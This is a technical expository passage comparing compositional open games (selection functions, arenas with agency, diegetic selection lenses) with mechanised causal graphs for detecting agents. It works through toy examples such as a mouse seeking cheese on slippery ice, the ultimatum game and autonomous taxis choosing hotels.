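The mouse observes nothing, so its strategy is just a move. If the continuation gives 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, the best response is to go right, and if the values are swapped, it is to go left. The decision specifies the best response to every possible continuation, including those that never arise. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, calls this the key distinguishing feature of compositional models of games, because a classical game has only one utility function.

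Ghani and colleagues let a decision use any selection function δ, not just the maximum, so the condition becomes σ′(*x*) ∈ δ(*k*). One of their examples is a judge in a contest who wants to have voted for the winner, whoever that is. The function *k* gives the winner that would result from each possible vote, and the judge accepts any vote *y* for which *k*(*y*) = *y*, without using a utility function. Two players who each want to match the other in this way are playing a coordination game. If one wants to match and the other wants to differ, the game is matching pennies, in which no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium.

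Components without players are *strategically trivial*, meaning that they have exactly one strategy and that this strategy is a best response to itself in every context. Ghani and colleagues add the second requirement because a profile should fail to be an equilibrium only when some player has a reason to deviate. Any function can be turned into such a component, whose play function computes the function's value.

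### How each component gets its own context

Suppose 𝒢 : (*X*, *S*) → (*Y*, *R*) is followed by ℋ : (*Y*, *R*) → (*Z*, *Q*), with strategy profiles σ and τ respectively. The combined game receives a state *x* and a continuation *k* : *Z* → *Q* from outside. The rule for *sequential composition* turns these into a separate context for each component.

- ℋ keeps the continuation *k*. Its state is P_𝒢(σ, *x*), the move that 𝒢 actually makes.
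- 𝒢 keeps the state *x*. Its continuation is *k*′(*y*) = C_ℋ(τ, *y*, *k*(P_ℋ(τ, *y*))).

The formula is easier to read from the inside out. If 𝒢 were to output the move *y*, ℋ would output P_ℋ(τ, *y*), and the outside world would return *k*(P_ℋ(τ, *y*)). The coplay function of ℋ would then turn that result into the coutility that goes back to 𝒢. The pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if σ′ is a best response to σ in the context of 𝒢 and τ′ is a best response to τ in the context of ℋ.

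The mouse example needs only one component that chooses. The original theory deals with definite moves, and Ghani and colleagues say that extending it to random strategies is possible but surprisingly difficult. For the mouse, however, letting the wires carry probabilities is enough.

| Component | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse (a decision) | A payoff, travelling backwards | A move, right or left |
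| Ice (a function) | The move | The probability *z* of ending up on the right: 0.75 after going right, 0.25 after going left |
| Cheese (a function) | The probability *z* | The probability of getting the cheese, 0.9*z* + 0.1(1 − *z*) |
| Bend in the wire | The probability of getting the cheese | The same number, travelling backwards |

The bend in the wire, or *counit*, is a strategically trivial component that turns a forward value into a backward one. Here it turns the probability of getting the cheese into the mouse's payoff. A second backward wire carries this number past the ice and the cheese to the mouse, unchanged. Wires cannot bend the other way, so no player can observe a payoff before making the move that leads to it.

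The composition rule now gives the mouse its continuation, which is still 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left. The ice, the cheese and the bend each have one strategy, which is always a best response, so equilibrium only requires that the mouse's move maximises the continuation. The game has one equilibrium, in which the mouse goes right.

A modeller can group these components in any order and get the same final game. If they join the ice, the cheese and the bend first, they get a box with no player in it, whose coplay function converts a move into a payoff. If they join the mouse and the ice first, they get a box that sends out a probability and takes in a payoff. This box has the same ports as a player who picks a probability directly.

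With two players, the first player's continuation has to include the second player's strategy. Hedges and colleagues use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a pie and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the pie has ten slices and the responder's strategy is to accept only if offered at least five. If the proposer tries to keep *y* slices, the continuation *k*′(*y*) is *y* when *y* is at most five and 0 otherwise, so the proposer's best response is to keep five. The responder's state is then this even split, and the responder's continuation gives 5 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so accepting is the best response. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium.

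This equilibrium depends on a threat the responder would have no reason to carry out, since accepting four slices is better than getting nothing. The condition for a decision applies to a strategy only at the state that actually occurs, so it doesn't constrain what the responder would do if offered four slices. Ghani and colleagues point out that their equilibria are Nash equilibria and need not be subgame-perfect. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume good play in every situation for their procedure to recover the correct game graph.

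In *parallel composition*, neither component observes the other. Each gets a continuation in which the other's move is held fixed:

*k*₁(*y*₁) = the first player's payoff from (*y*₁, the second player's move)
*k*₂(*y*₂) = the second player's payoff from (the first player's move, *y*₂).

Hedges and colleagues give the example of two people who want to meet in New York and must each choose between Grand Central Terminal and the Empire State Building. Each gets 2 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If the second person goes to Grand Central, the first person's continuation assigns 2 to Grand Central and 0 to the Empire State Building. The second person's continuation depends on the first person's choice in the same way. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which they go to the same place.

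These rules produce Nash equilibria because each local context varies one player's move and keeps everyone else's strategy fixed, so a player maximises in that context exactly when they cannot gain by changing strategy alone. Ghani and colleagues prove that composed decisions have exactly the standard best responses in simultaneous games, and in sequential games where the players move in a fixed order and see every earlier move. Ghani (2025) writes the simultaneous case as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax, where argmax is the selection function that picks the maximum and ⊗ is parallel composition. Nash equilibrium therefore follows from individual choices and does not have to be assumed separately for the whole game.

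The same paper extends the theory to players who optimise only approximately. Ghani calls a strategy acceptable to within ε if it would be exactly acceptable under some continuation that differs from the real one by at most ε at every move. Lowering the mouse's payoff for going right by 0.20 and raising its payoff for going left by 0.20 makes both 0.50. Going left is therefore acceptable to within 0.20 but not to within 0.10.

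Ghani proves that, when the sets of moves are finite, a parallel game has exactly the same approximate equilibria as the game built from approximate versions of its components. For sequential games, Ghani proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the whole is an equilibrium of the approximate parts, and thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable. Errors can also grow, within limits, from one component to the next. These results still go further than the theorem of Kenton and colleagues, which covers only agents that optimise exactly. Allowing for inexact optimisation is easier here because Ghani is not trying to detect the players from their behaviour.

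### An open game need not say who is playing

A decision is one example of an open game, but the general definition is much looser. Ghani and colleagues impose "no conditions whatsoever" on the four parts, so the best-response function need not pick what is best for anyone. A game with the mouse's ports and strategies would still be an open game if its best-response function picked left in every context, or never accepted anything.

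In practice, modellers build games from decisions, functions and bends in wires, and Ghani and colleagues state that decisions are the only basic components that play a role in strategic reasoning. One can then identify the players from how the game was built, but not reliably from the finished game, because players, utility functions and whole games are all the same kind of object. Under the notion of equality that Ghani and colleagues use, a two-player game can even equal a one-player game.

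Agents who move more than once also pose a difficulty. Each decision's move is tested with all other decisions held fixed, so an agent with two decisions behaves like two players with the same interests. Nothing in the four parts connects the two decisions. Capucci and colleagues supply that connection, and the missing notion of player, in their paper on game trees.

### Arenas and preferences

The repair separates what players can do from what they want. Capucci and colleagues start with a *lens*, which is a pair of functions. One takes an observation forwards to a move, and the other takes the observation and a returned utility backwards to a coutility. An ordinary open game already contains a lens for each strategy profile. A *parametrised lens* has an additional port, usually drawn at the top, where a strategy profile comes in and a reward goes out. If Ω is the set of strategy profiles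 and ℧ the set of rewards, its two functions are

play : Ω × *X* → *Y*
coplay : Ω × *X* × *R* → ℧ × *S*.

This parametrised lens is the *arena*. It contains the rules, the flow of information and the rewards, but no preferences. An *open game with agency* is an arena together with a selection function ε, which takes a function from Ω to ℧ and returns the acceptable strategy profiles.

Given a state and a continuation, the arena reduces to a function from strategies to rewards. The selection function ε takes this function and returns the equilibrium strategies. For the mouse, the rewards are 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, so if ε is argmax, the mouse goes right. A mouse that wanted to avoid cheese would have the same arena, but its ε would be argmin and it would go left.

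The players form an index set *P*. Each player *p* has a set Ω_p of strategies, a set ℧_p of rewards and a selection function ε_p, and a strategy profile contains one strategy from each Ω_p. A rule called the *Nash product* combines the selection functions. It accepts a profile if every player accepts their own part while everyone else's part stays fixed, the same test as in parallel composition. A player can now own several decisions and consider changing them together, because a strategy in Ω_p can cover all of them.

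The modeller must specify who the players are through the index set *P*, which can be any set. Capucci and colleagues even allow "dummy" players, who have exactly one strategy and take no part in the interaction.

Capucci and colleagues attach preferences last because preferences, unlike arenas, do not combine well. After joining two arenas, a modeller may need to change how the strategies at the top port relate to the moves below. For instance, the modeller may want to add up the money a player earns in each round, so that the selection function depends only on the total, or to force a player to make the same move in situations that the player cannot tell apart. They call this change *reparametrisation*. It is straightforward for an arena, but there is no general way to adapt a selection function to match.

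Suppose the mouse plays on two mornings and adds up its payoffs. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 on the first morning and 0.2 on the second. Going right is worth 0.70 on the first morning and 0.35 on the second, and going left is worth 0.30 and 0.65. If the modeller attaches argmax before adding any restriction, it selects right on the first morning and left on the second, for a total of 1.35. But if the mouse can't tell the mornings apart, it has to make the same move on both, so that pair is unavailable, and the selection doesn't show which of the remaining strategies is better. If the modeller first restricts the arena to a single repeated move and then attaches argmax, argmax compares 1.05 for always going right with 0.95 for always going left, and the mouse goes right.

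Capucci and colleagues build the whole arena, work out which strategies each player actually has, and only then give each player a selection function. This seems unnecessary when every player maximises, because every player gets the same argmax. Capucci and colleagues leave open how to characterise such uniform assignments of preferences mathematically. An answer might let modellers compose games with the players' preferences already in place.

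### Controllers and the parameter port

The top port is also used outside game theory. In the cybernetics paper by Capucci and colleagues, the environment connects to the ports at the sides of a process, and the controller connects to the port at the top. The paper works with *optics*, a generalisation of lenses, but the ports are arranged in the same way.

A neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come in at the top. The forward pass computes a prediction from the parameters and an input. The backward pass computes a desired change in the parameters from a desired change in the prediction, and sends it out at the top. A rule attached to the port, such as gradient descent, then replaces the parameters *p* with *p* − α∇*p*, where ∇*p* is the computed change and α sets the step size.

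Capucci and colleagues illustrate what the controller contributes with a generative adversarial network. A generator network produces images, and a discriminator network gives each image a score that should be low if the image looks real. The generator's parameters change to lower the score of its images, and the discriminator's change to raise it. Both networks receive the same training signal. They work against each other because the rule attached at the top is gradient descent for the generator and gradient ascent for the discriminator, much as the two mice differed in whether they took the minimum or the maximum.

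The port is not a test for agency. Capucci and colleagues say that agency belongs to the model because, mathematically, a parametrised process is an ordinary process with its inputs arranged differently. For example, the probability that the mouse keeps its grip is an input to the ice, and a modeller could draw that input at the top. The diagram would then show the slipperiness of the ice as under a controller's influence, though the ice had not changed.

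*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* shows how much such choices matter in a learning system. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto divide a reinforcement learner into a model, an agent and an environment, each a two-way process. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each state, and this table is part of the model. The model's forward pass turns the table into a policy, and its backward pass turns experience into corrections to the table. The policy enters the agent at the top port, and the agent only applies it to the current state and passes back what happened.

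The component labelled "agent" therefore contains neither the estimates nor the procedure that improves them. In actor-critic methods, the actor and the critic are also both parts of the model. Neither is an agent here, although the critic was the only agent in Christiano's drawing. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto do link the word "agent" to having a choice, however. They suggest that "observer" would be a better name when there is only one possible action and the system just learns to predict rewards.

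### Putting the player's reasoning inside the game

Capucci later objected that open games with agency contain no agents. In the cybernetics framework, a controller is supposed to be a process connected to the top port, as gradient descent is. In an open game with agency, the selection function is only a label on that port, so nothing in the system compares strategies. The modeller has to close off the arena, extract a function from strategies to rewards, and apply the selection function to it outside the system.

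The objection borrows a term from the study of narrative, where something is *diegetic* if it exists within the world of the story, as dialogue does but a voice-over does not. In the talk *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (2022), Capucci distinguished a game's "model dynamics", in which moves go forwards and payoffs come back, from its "counterfactual dynamics", in which players consider what would have happened otherwise. Modellers specify the model dynamics, but the players' reasoning belongs to the counterfactual dynamics. The later paper, *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (Capucci, 2023), brings this reasoning into the system with two changes.

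One change in the diegetic version is that the backward wires give a player the entire payoff function, rather than just the payoff of the move the player made. For the mouse, the wire leaving the cheese carries the function that maps any probability *z* of ending up on the right to the payoff 0.9*z* + 0.1(1 − *z*). The ice converts this into a function of the mouse's move by substituting the *z* that each move leads to. The mouse therefore receives both values, 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, whichever way it went.

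This also gives the coplay function a clearer purpose. Capucci complains that in most earlier examples it either passes values along unchanged or discards them, so its purpose is hard to see. In the mouse example, the payoff passed the ice and the cheese unchanged. In the new version, the play function determines the coplay function, which converts the payoffs of later outcomes into payoffs of earlier moves.

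The other change turns the selection function into a process called the *selection lens*. It takes the player's current strategy and the payoff function, and returns the set of strategies the player would be willing to switch to. Connecting this lens to the arena and supplying a context gives a function from strategy profiles to sets of strategy profiles. For the mouse, this function maps both right and left to the set containing only right.

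A strategy profile is a *fixpoint* if it belongs to the set it leads to. Right is a fixpoint and left is not. Capucci proves that when the players maximise their own payoffs, the fixpoints are exactly the Nash equilibria. With several players, another component, the "Nashator", takes the payoff function for all their strategies together and gives each player the part that shows what they could gain by deviating alone.

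The feedback can also be *regret*, which is each strategy's payoff minus the current strategy's payoff. A mouse going left then receives +0.40 for right and 0 for left, and one going right receives 0 for right and −0.40 for left. Capucci finds this form more convincing because it resembles the feedback in a neural network, which also describes the effect of a change.

For simplicity, the 2023 paper uses one set of payoffs for every game. This lets players see each other's payoffs and, as Capucci admits, defeats the point of composing games with different numbers of players. He says a better version can avoid this, and he leaves a general method for obtaining the equilibria of a composite game to later work. The modeller still chooses the selection lens. Capucci connects a maximising lens to the top port because players in classical game theory maximise, and the theorem describes what follows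 from that assumption.

The selection lens assumes that a player has more information than gradient descent gives a neural network. Gradient descent receives only the slope of the loss at the current parameters, which shows the effect of small changes but may be misleading about large ones. The selection lens receives the payoff of every alternative, however different from the current strategy. The mouse in the open game therefore has the correct value for going left even if it has never gone left, whereas the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' repeated experiments has to learn from earlier episodes.

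## Is adapting to a changed mechanism the same as best-responding to a context?

The mouse compares the same two payoffs, 0.70 and 0.30, and goes right whether it learns them over many episodes or receives them along a wire. The two frameworks might describe the same idea in different terms. An agent in a mechanised causal graph changes its rule when a mechanism changes, much as a player's best response in an open game changes when its context changes. There seems to be no published translation between causal games and open games, so this correspondence is based directly on their definitions. It is close for a single player who maximises a payoff, and weaker for players with other goals or inexact ones.

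### How mechanisms determine the continuation

For any *p* and *q*, the mouse's continuation is

*k*(right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)
*k*(left) = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Setting the two mechanisms therefore also sets the continuation. Moving the cheese swaps the two payoffs, which reverses the best response. Algorithm 1 detects this reversal and draws the arrow *Ũ* → *D̃*.

The same reasoning works for any decision *D* that observes nothing. Let δ be its selection function. Hold every mechanism fixed except those of *D* and one other variable *W*, and write *k_w* for the continuation that *D* receives when the mechanism of *W* is set to *w*. Ties aside, Algorithm 1 draws the arrow *W̃* → *D̃* if some settings of the fixed mechanisms allow two values *w* and *w*′ for which

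δ(*k_w*) ≠ δ(*k_w*′).

Here *W* can be another player's decision. Open games build the other players' strategies into each player's continuation, and Algorithm 1 treats their decision rules as mechanisms and holds them fixed. In the ultimatum game with ten slices, suppose the responder lowers the smallest acceptable offer from five slices to three. This changes the proposer's continuation, so the proposer's best response changes from keeping five slices to keeping seven. A causal modeller would draw an arrow from the responder's decision rule to the proposer's.

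The causal test thus checks whether a component's choice depends on its continuation, but only for continuations that an experimenter can produce. Varying *p* and *q* always gives the mouse two payoffs that add up to 1. An open-game decision also specifies what the mouse would do if the payoffs were 3 for going right and −7 for going left, which no experiment with this ice and cheese could check.

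### Players who ignore their payoffs

Some open games contain a player whose choice does not depend on the continuation. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) defines an agent as a basic component that returns no coutility, has every possible strategy available and judges strategies by any preference function. A mouse whose preference function accepts only "left" in every context is an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes it, because no change to the ice or the cheese changes its rule. Algorithm 1 draws no arrows into the rule, and Algorithm 2 labels the mouse's move as chance.

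Open games distinguish this stubborn mouse from a machine that always outputs "left". The machine is a strategically trivial component, which *Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018) calls a zero-player game. It has only one strategy, while the mouse has two and rejects one. Bolt and colleagues count two open games as equivalent only if every strategy in each has a counterpart in the other that plays the same way. The mouse's strategy of going right has no counterpart in the machine, so the two games are not equivalent. However, an experimenter who varied the ice and the cheese would see both go left every time.

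Which verdict is better depends on the purpose. An economist may want to count a player as an agent if it could have done otherwise, even though it is committed to one move. Someone looking for systems that act for reasons would exclude that player, because it would make the same move whatever the outcome.

### What the continuation leaves out

Many different worlds can produce a continuation of 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. The original mouse, with *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, has this continuation, and so does a mouse on dry ground (*p* = 1) whose cheese is on the right with probability 0.7. The decision component receives the same context in both cases, so we cannot tell from its best-response function whether the mouse values cheese or being in a particular square.

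Terminal edges can show this, because the experimenter cuts each variable off from its effects and checks whether the mouse still responds when that variable's mechanism changes. A modeller can run the same test on a string diagram as long as the boxes remain separate. Replacing the cheese box with one that always pays 0.50 gives the mouse a continuation that pays 0.50 for either move, whatever the ice is like, so the best response no longer depends on the ice. But if the modeller has already joined the ice, the cheese and the bend in the wire, the result is a single box that pays 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, with no separate ice to intervene on.

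An open-game modeller needs the test less, because they have already decided what the player values by choosing what to send back as a reward. But that choice can hide detail. When the mouse plays on two mornings that it cannot tell apart, its selection function receives only the totals, 1.05 for always going right and 0.95 for always going left.

A causal modeller can give each morning's payoff its own node, since Kenton and colleagues take an agent's utility to be the sum of its utility variables. If the cheese is never on the right on the second morning, always going right earns 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95 and always going left earns 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05, so the mouse switches to left. A similar change on the first morning also makes it switch. Both payoffs therefore have terminal edges to the mouse's rule, so the graph shows that the mouse values two things.

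The variable that the procedure labels as the utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph leaves out the payoff and keeps only the mouse's move and position, the procedure labels the position as the utility.

### Sets of best responses

The function argmax returns a set, which can contain more than one move. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the cheese becomes equally likely to be on either side, both moves have an expected payoff of 0.50, and the set of best responses grows from right alone to right and left. A mouse that breaks ties in favour of right still goes right, so the set of best responses changes but the mouse's behaviour does not.

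Influence diagrams have a version of relevance that also compares sets. Hammond and colleagues (2021) call a chance or utility variable *probabilistically relevant* to a decision if the set of optimal rules for that decision varies with the variable's probability distribution. This notion is closer to the open-game definition than a mechanism arrow is.

In practice the two versions agree about which arrows are possible. Hammond and colleagues give a test that uses only the diagram. They add an extra cause to the variable and assume the agent already knows its own observations and its own move. If learning about the extra cause could still give the agent information about the utilities its decision affects, the variable is relevant for some choice of probabilities and policies. Otherwise it is never relevant. In the mouse example, grit on the ice could be an extra cause of the mouse's position.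 Knowing about the grit helps to predict the payoff even when the move is known, so the ice is relevant. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their five assumptions, the same test determines exactly which mechanism arrows Algorithm 1 draws into a decision's rule.

Comparing sets of best responses would also remove the need for fixed tie-breaking. When the mouse always ends up on the right, both moves are best responses wherever the cheese is, so the set does not change. But an experimenter sees only the move the mouse settles on, and has to assume that the mouse breaks ties consistently before treating a change of move as evidence that the set has changed.

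### Situations that never arise

Kenton and colleagues require good play in every situation, whereas in open games, play only has to be good in the situation that occurs. This difference can affect the causal graph's arrows as well as the equilibria.

Hammond and colleagues give an example with two autonomous taxis and two hotels, one expensive and one cheap. The first taxi parks outside one of the hotels, and the second sees which one before choosing. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for customers. If the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second earns 3 by going to the cheap one and 2 by joining the first. If the first taxi is at the cheap hotel, the second does better at the expensive one. The sensible rule for the second taxi is always to take the other hotel, whatever rule the first taxi follows, so no arrow should run from the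 first taxi's rule to the second's.

The open-game condition gives a different answer. If the first taxi goes to the expensive hotel, the second taxi's acceptable rules are "take the other hotel" and "always go to the cheap hotel", because both send it to the cheap hotel in that case. If the first taxi goes to the cheap hotel, the acceptable rules are "take the other hotel" and "always go to the expensive hotel". The acceptable rules have changed, so someone who compared the two sets would draw an arrow that does not belong in the graph.

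To remove it, the modeller has to require a good choice in every state the first taxi could bring about. Bolt and colleagues point out that an open game can capture subgame-perfect equilibria in this way, but only with an operator that the basic theory lacks. Random behaviour can have the same effect. In their version of open games with chance, a player must choose well after every observation that has positive probability. If the first taxi occasionally goes to the wrong hotel, the second taxi's rule must work well whichever hotel the first taxi goes to, and the only such rule is "take the other hotel".

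### Goals other than maximising

Some selection functions other than argmax pass the causal test. For example, a mouse that avoids cheese changes direction when the cheese moves, but has no reason to do so when its move has no effect. Algorithms 1 and 2 produce the same game graph for this mouse as for one that likes cheese, because the graph shows which variable the agent cares about but not whether the agent wants it high or low. The avoidant mouse strictly violates the assumption that agents maximise *U*, although it does maximise −*U*.

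The judge who wants to have voted for the winner fails the test for a decision. Let *D* be the judge's vote and *W* the winner, with one arrow *D* → *W*. If the experimenter arranges for Alice to win however the judge votes, the judge votes for Alice, and likewise for Bob. The judge's rule therefore responds to the mechanism of *W* even though the vote has no effect. A terminal edge must disappear when the decision loses its effects, so Algorithm 1 removes the terminal mark and Algorithm 2 finds no decision. In Ghani and colleagues' theory, however, the judge is an ordinary player whose choice depends on the continuation.

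The example shows that a player's choice can depend on the continuation without the player having a terminal edge. When an experimenter cuts a decision off from its effects, every move leads to the same result, so the continuation is constant. To have a terminal edge, a player must make the same choice for every constant continuation. A maximiser or minimiser with fixed tie-breaking meets this condition, because all moves are then equally good. The judge's choice changes with the constant, because a different constant means a different winner.

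A causal modeller can recover the judge as an agent by adding a utility variable that equals 1 when the vote matches the winner and 0 otherwise. The judge then maximises this utility and has no reason to respond once the vote affects neither the winner nor the utility. But to add the right variable, the modeller has to know what the judge wants.

### Players who are nearly optimal

Ghani's approximate game theory also accepts a move to within ε if it is optimal for some continuation that differs from the actual one by at most ε. The more usual measure calls a move ε-optimal if its payoff is within ε of the best available. Ghani shows that every move acceptable to within ε is 2ε-optimal and that, if there are finitely many moves, every ε-optimal move is acceptable to within ε. The factor of two is sometimes needed, since the mouse's payoff from going left is 0.40 below the best available,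 but going left is acceptable to within 0.20.

Suppose the mouse accepts any move whose expected payoff is within 0.20 of the best. With *p* = 0.75, both moves are acceptable whether *q* is 0.9 or 0.1, so moving the cheese no longer reveals the arrow, as it did for an exact maximiser. To reveal it, the experimenter has to increase the difference between the two moves' payoffs. On dry ground the payoffs are 0.90 and 0.10, so only right is acceptable when *q* = 0.9 and only left when *q* = 0.1.

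Larger stakes do not resolve the case of the mouse that habitually goes left on very slippery ice. When it has a 50% chance of getting cheese whichever way it goes, both moves yield 0.50 and both are acceptable, so the habit is consistent with Ghani's theory. The mouse's behaviour changes with how slippery the ice is, even though the set of acceptable moves does not, and Algorithm 1 has access only to behaviour.

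If the mouse instead always takes its favourite among the acceptable moves, the procedure gives the right answer. The mouse follows the cheese on dry ground. When its move makes no difference, or a coin toss decides the payoff, both moves are acceptable and it takes its favourite each time. For this mouse, the procedure depends more on consistency than on exact optimisation. Kenton and colleagues' theorem does not cover such agents, and a version that did would have to handle several imperfect agents responding to one another.

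### Adding chance

The mouse observes nothing, so letting the wires carry probabilities was enough. A player who observes something uncertain also has to work out what the observation implies, and Bolt and colleagues developed *Bayesian open games* to handle this.

Letting every function return a random result does not work. When two components are joined, the backward pass starts from the original observation and recalculates what the first component did. If that component involves chance, the two calculations can give different results. For example, the mouse might keep its grip in the forward pass but slip in the backward pass. The rules of composition then fail, and how a modeller groups the components could affect the game. Bolt and colleagues avoid this by having the forward pass store a private record of what happened, which the backward pass reads.

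The context also changes, and now consists of a set of hidden states, a joint distribution over hidden states and observations, and a payoff function that can depend on the hidden state. A Bayesian agent updates its beliefs after an observation and then maximises its expected payoff.

One of their examples has two coins biased towards the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each coin lands on that side with probability 0.75. The agent flips one coin and sees the result, while somebody flips the other in secret. The agent scores 1 for guessing the secret result correctly and 0 otherwise. The coins match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 5/8, so the best rule is to guess whatever the first coin showed.

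Now suppose an experimenter swaps the agent's coin for one with the opposite bias, and the agent knows. The coins now match with probability 3/8, so the best rule is to guess the opposite of what the agent observes. The swap changes nothing after the guess, since the payoffs are still the same function of the guess and the secret coin. The agent adapts because the same observation now supports a different belief about the secret coin. An arrow into a decision's mechanism can therefore come from a change in what the player believes, as well as from a change in what its moves lead to. The correspondence has to use the whole context, including the distribution of hidden states and observations.

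### An indirect route through game trees

There seems to be no direct translation between the two frameworks, but researchers on each side have related theirs to ordinary game trees. In a game tree, each branching point is a player's choice or a chance event, and each leaf gives the players' payoffs.

Hammond and colleagues convert influence diagrams into trees. Their procedure lists the variables so that causes come before effects, then branches on each in turn. Decisions that the agent cannot tell apart share an *information set*, where the agent must act the same way. The tree has to branch on every chance variable and decision to keep the diagram's structure, but finding equilibria only requires branching on decisions and on what the agents observe. Their software builds this smaller tree, from which it may be impossible to reconstruct the diagram.

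Capucci and colleagues convert game trees into open games with agency. Each branching point becomes a simple decision, followed by a component that lets the earlier moves determine which part of the game comes next. Reparametrisation then assigns each player all of their decisions and requires the same move at every node in an information set. Each player's selection function is argmax.

| Step | What carries over | What may not |
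|---|---|---|
| Influence diagram to tree | Expected payoffs, Nash equilibria, and equilibria that survive small random mistakes by the players | Unobserved chance variables, if the tree is the smaller one; some of the diagram's subgames |
| Tree to open game | Players, information sets and Nash equilibria | Chance events, which these trees do not include; subgame-perfect equilibrium, left to future work |

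A subgame-perfect equilibrium of a diagram is also subgame-perfect in the tree, but the reverse doesn't always hold, because a diagram can have more self-contained parts than the tree. Hammond and colleagues give an example with four such parts in the diagram and none in the tree. A profile can then be subgame-perfect in the tree while including a poor choice that subgame perfection in the diagram would rule out.

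The mouse example can be turned into a game tree and then into an open game. If the location of the cheese is a separate chance variable, the full tree branches on the mouse's move, its position and the location of the cheese, and has eight leaves. The smaller tree branches only on the move and has two leaves, with expected payoffs of 0.70 and 0.30. It contains no chance events, so Capucci and colleagues' construction applies and gives an open game in which the mouse goes right.

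The same approach does not work for the hiring game. The worker observes their own temperament before deciding about university, so even the smaller tree must branch on a chance event. Hammond and colleagues mention that chance can be treated as a player, nature, with a fixed random policy, but strategies in Capucci and colleagues' trees are deterministic. The hiring game therefore needs something like a Bayesian open game. Bolt and colleagues show how to represent games in which players learn private information and then move simultaneously. One of their examples is a similar game about education, in which an applicant is talented with probability 1/10 and university costs more for the untalented. In their version, the employer sets the wage without seeing whether the applicant went to university. To represent the hiring game, a modeller would also have to use sequential composition to pass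 the worker's decision to the employer.

Even where both steps of the translation work, they preserve equilibria but not the test for agency. The translation starts from a diagram in which someone has already marked the decisions, and it copies those marks. Suppose a modeller mistakenly draws the ice as a player whose utility is always zero, so that every rule is a best response for it. The ice then has its own branching points in the tree and a selection function in the open game, and both steps preserve the equilibria of the mistaken game. Only an experiment on the mechanisms would show that the ice never adapts to anything.

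An equilibrium is also defined for one setting of the mechanisms, while the causal test compares several. A modeller could translate the mouse's diagram separately for each *p* and *q* and compare the resulting best responses, which would recover the arrows into the mouse's rule. But the settings *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 1, *q* = 0.7 produce the same two-leaf tree, so the modeller would have to record separately which setting produced which game. The modeller would also have to make the cuts for terminal edges in the diagram before translating it.

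The route also avoids the cases where the two frameworks disagree most. Every player in a translated game maximises, so the stubborn mouse and the judge never appear. Capucci and colleagues describe the games that come from trees as a small subclass of open games.

A direct translation would need to keep each mechanism as a separate part of the diagram. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) already represents causal models this way, with a box for each mechanism. It covers both hard and soft interventions, and defines *open causal models*, which have inputs from outside. Extending this framework to open games would require adding payoffs that travel backwards and players who choose between strategies. Expressing the causal test as well would require letting the contents of one box depend on the contents of another, as the mouse's rule depends on the ice.

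## How does each framework count agents and treat groups of them?

Most agents make more than one decision, and many systems contain more than one agent, so a modeller needs a way to tell which decisions belong to the same agent. In mechanised causal graphs, Algorithm 2 identifies them from the results of experiments, whereas in open games the modeller assigns decisions to agents.

### Colours and regrouping

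Algorithm 2 gives one colour to all the decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, whichever way the edges point. When two decisions get the same colour, it is usually because they serve the same utility.

Kenton and colleagues apply this to a program that acts twice and whose actions a human may override. The program's decisions affect the world only through the actions that take place, and a single utility depends on the outcome. Terminal edges run from the mechanism of that utility to both decision rules, so the two decisions get the same colour. The human gets no colour, because the graph represents the overriding as a chance variable.

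The rule can also split one agent into two. Suppose the mouse looks for cheese on two mornings and can tell them apart. Each morning's move affects only that morning's payoff. No terminal edge connects the two mornings, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept such results because, if one can reason about two groups of decisions independently, no experiment can show whether the same agent makes both. Here the split is harmless, since one mouse and two mice would make the same moves. If the mouse needed only one piece of cheese to last both days, a single utility would depend on both moves, and Algorithm 2 would find one agent.

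Open games start with the opposite problem, because when a modeller joins two arenas, the combined arena keeps both lists of players. A mouse that appears in both arenas therefore counts as two players. Capucci and colleagues correct this by *regrouping*. The modeller supplies a function *r* from the old list of players to a new one, and each new player receives the strategies and rewards of all the old players that *r* sends to it. For the two mornings, *r* sends both "mouse on the first morning" and "mouse on the second morning" to "mouse". The new player's strategy is a pair of moves, and its reward is a pair of payoffs.

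A modeller can use any function to regroup agents, so they could just as easily group the mouse with a cat. The wiring between two arenas does not determine whether the same player acts in both. In a talk on this work, Capucci and colleagues described this as "agency is non-local".

Regrouping keeps the same set of strategy profiles but changes which parts of a profile one player can alter at once, which affects the equilibria.

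### Players with equal rewards

Capucci and colleagues show the effect with two game trees that have the same moves. One tree has three players, here called Ann, Bob and Cleo. Ann goes left or right. If she goes left, Bob moves next, and if she goes right, Cleo does.

| Ann's move | Next move | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Cleo's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Bob goes left | 1 | 3 | 1 |
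| Left | Bob goes right | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Right | Cleo goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Cleo goes right | 8 | 5 | 8 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for all three to plan to go left. If only Ann changed her plan, her payoff would fall from 1 to 0, and if only Bob changed his, his payoff would fall from 3 to 0. If only Cleo changed hers, her payoff would stay the same, because her turn never comes.

In the other tree, Ann makes Cleo's decision as well as her own. She can now change both moves together and get 8 instead of 1, so going left everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. The three-player tree has two other equilibria, which differ only in Bob's plan. Ann and Cleo go right in both, and both remain equilibria when Ann makes Cleo's decision.

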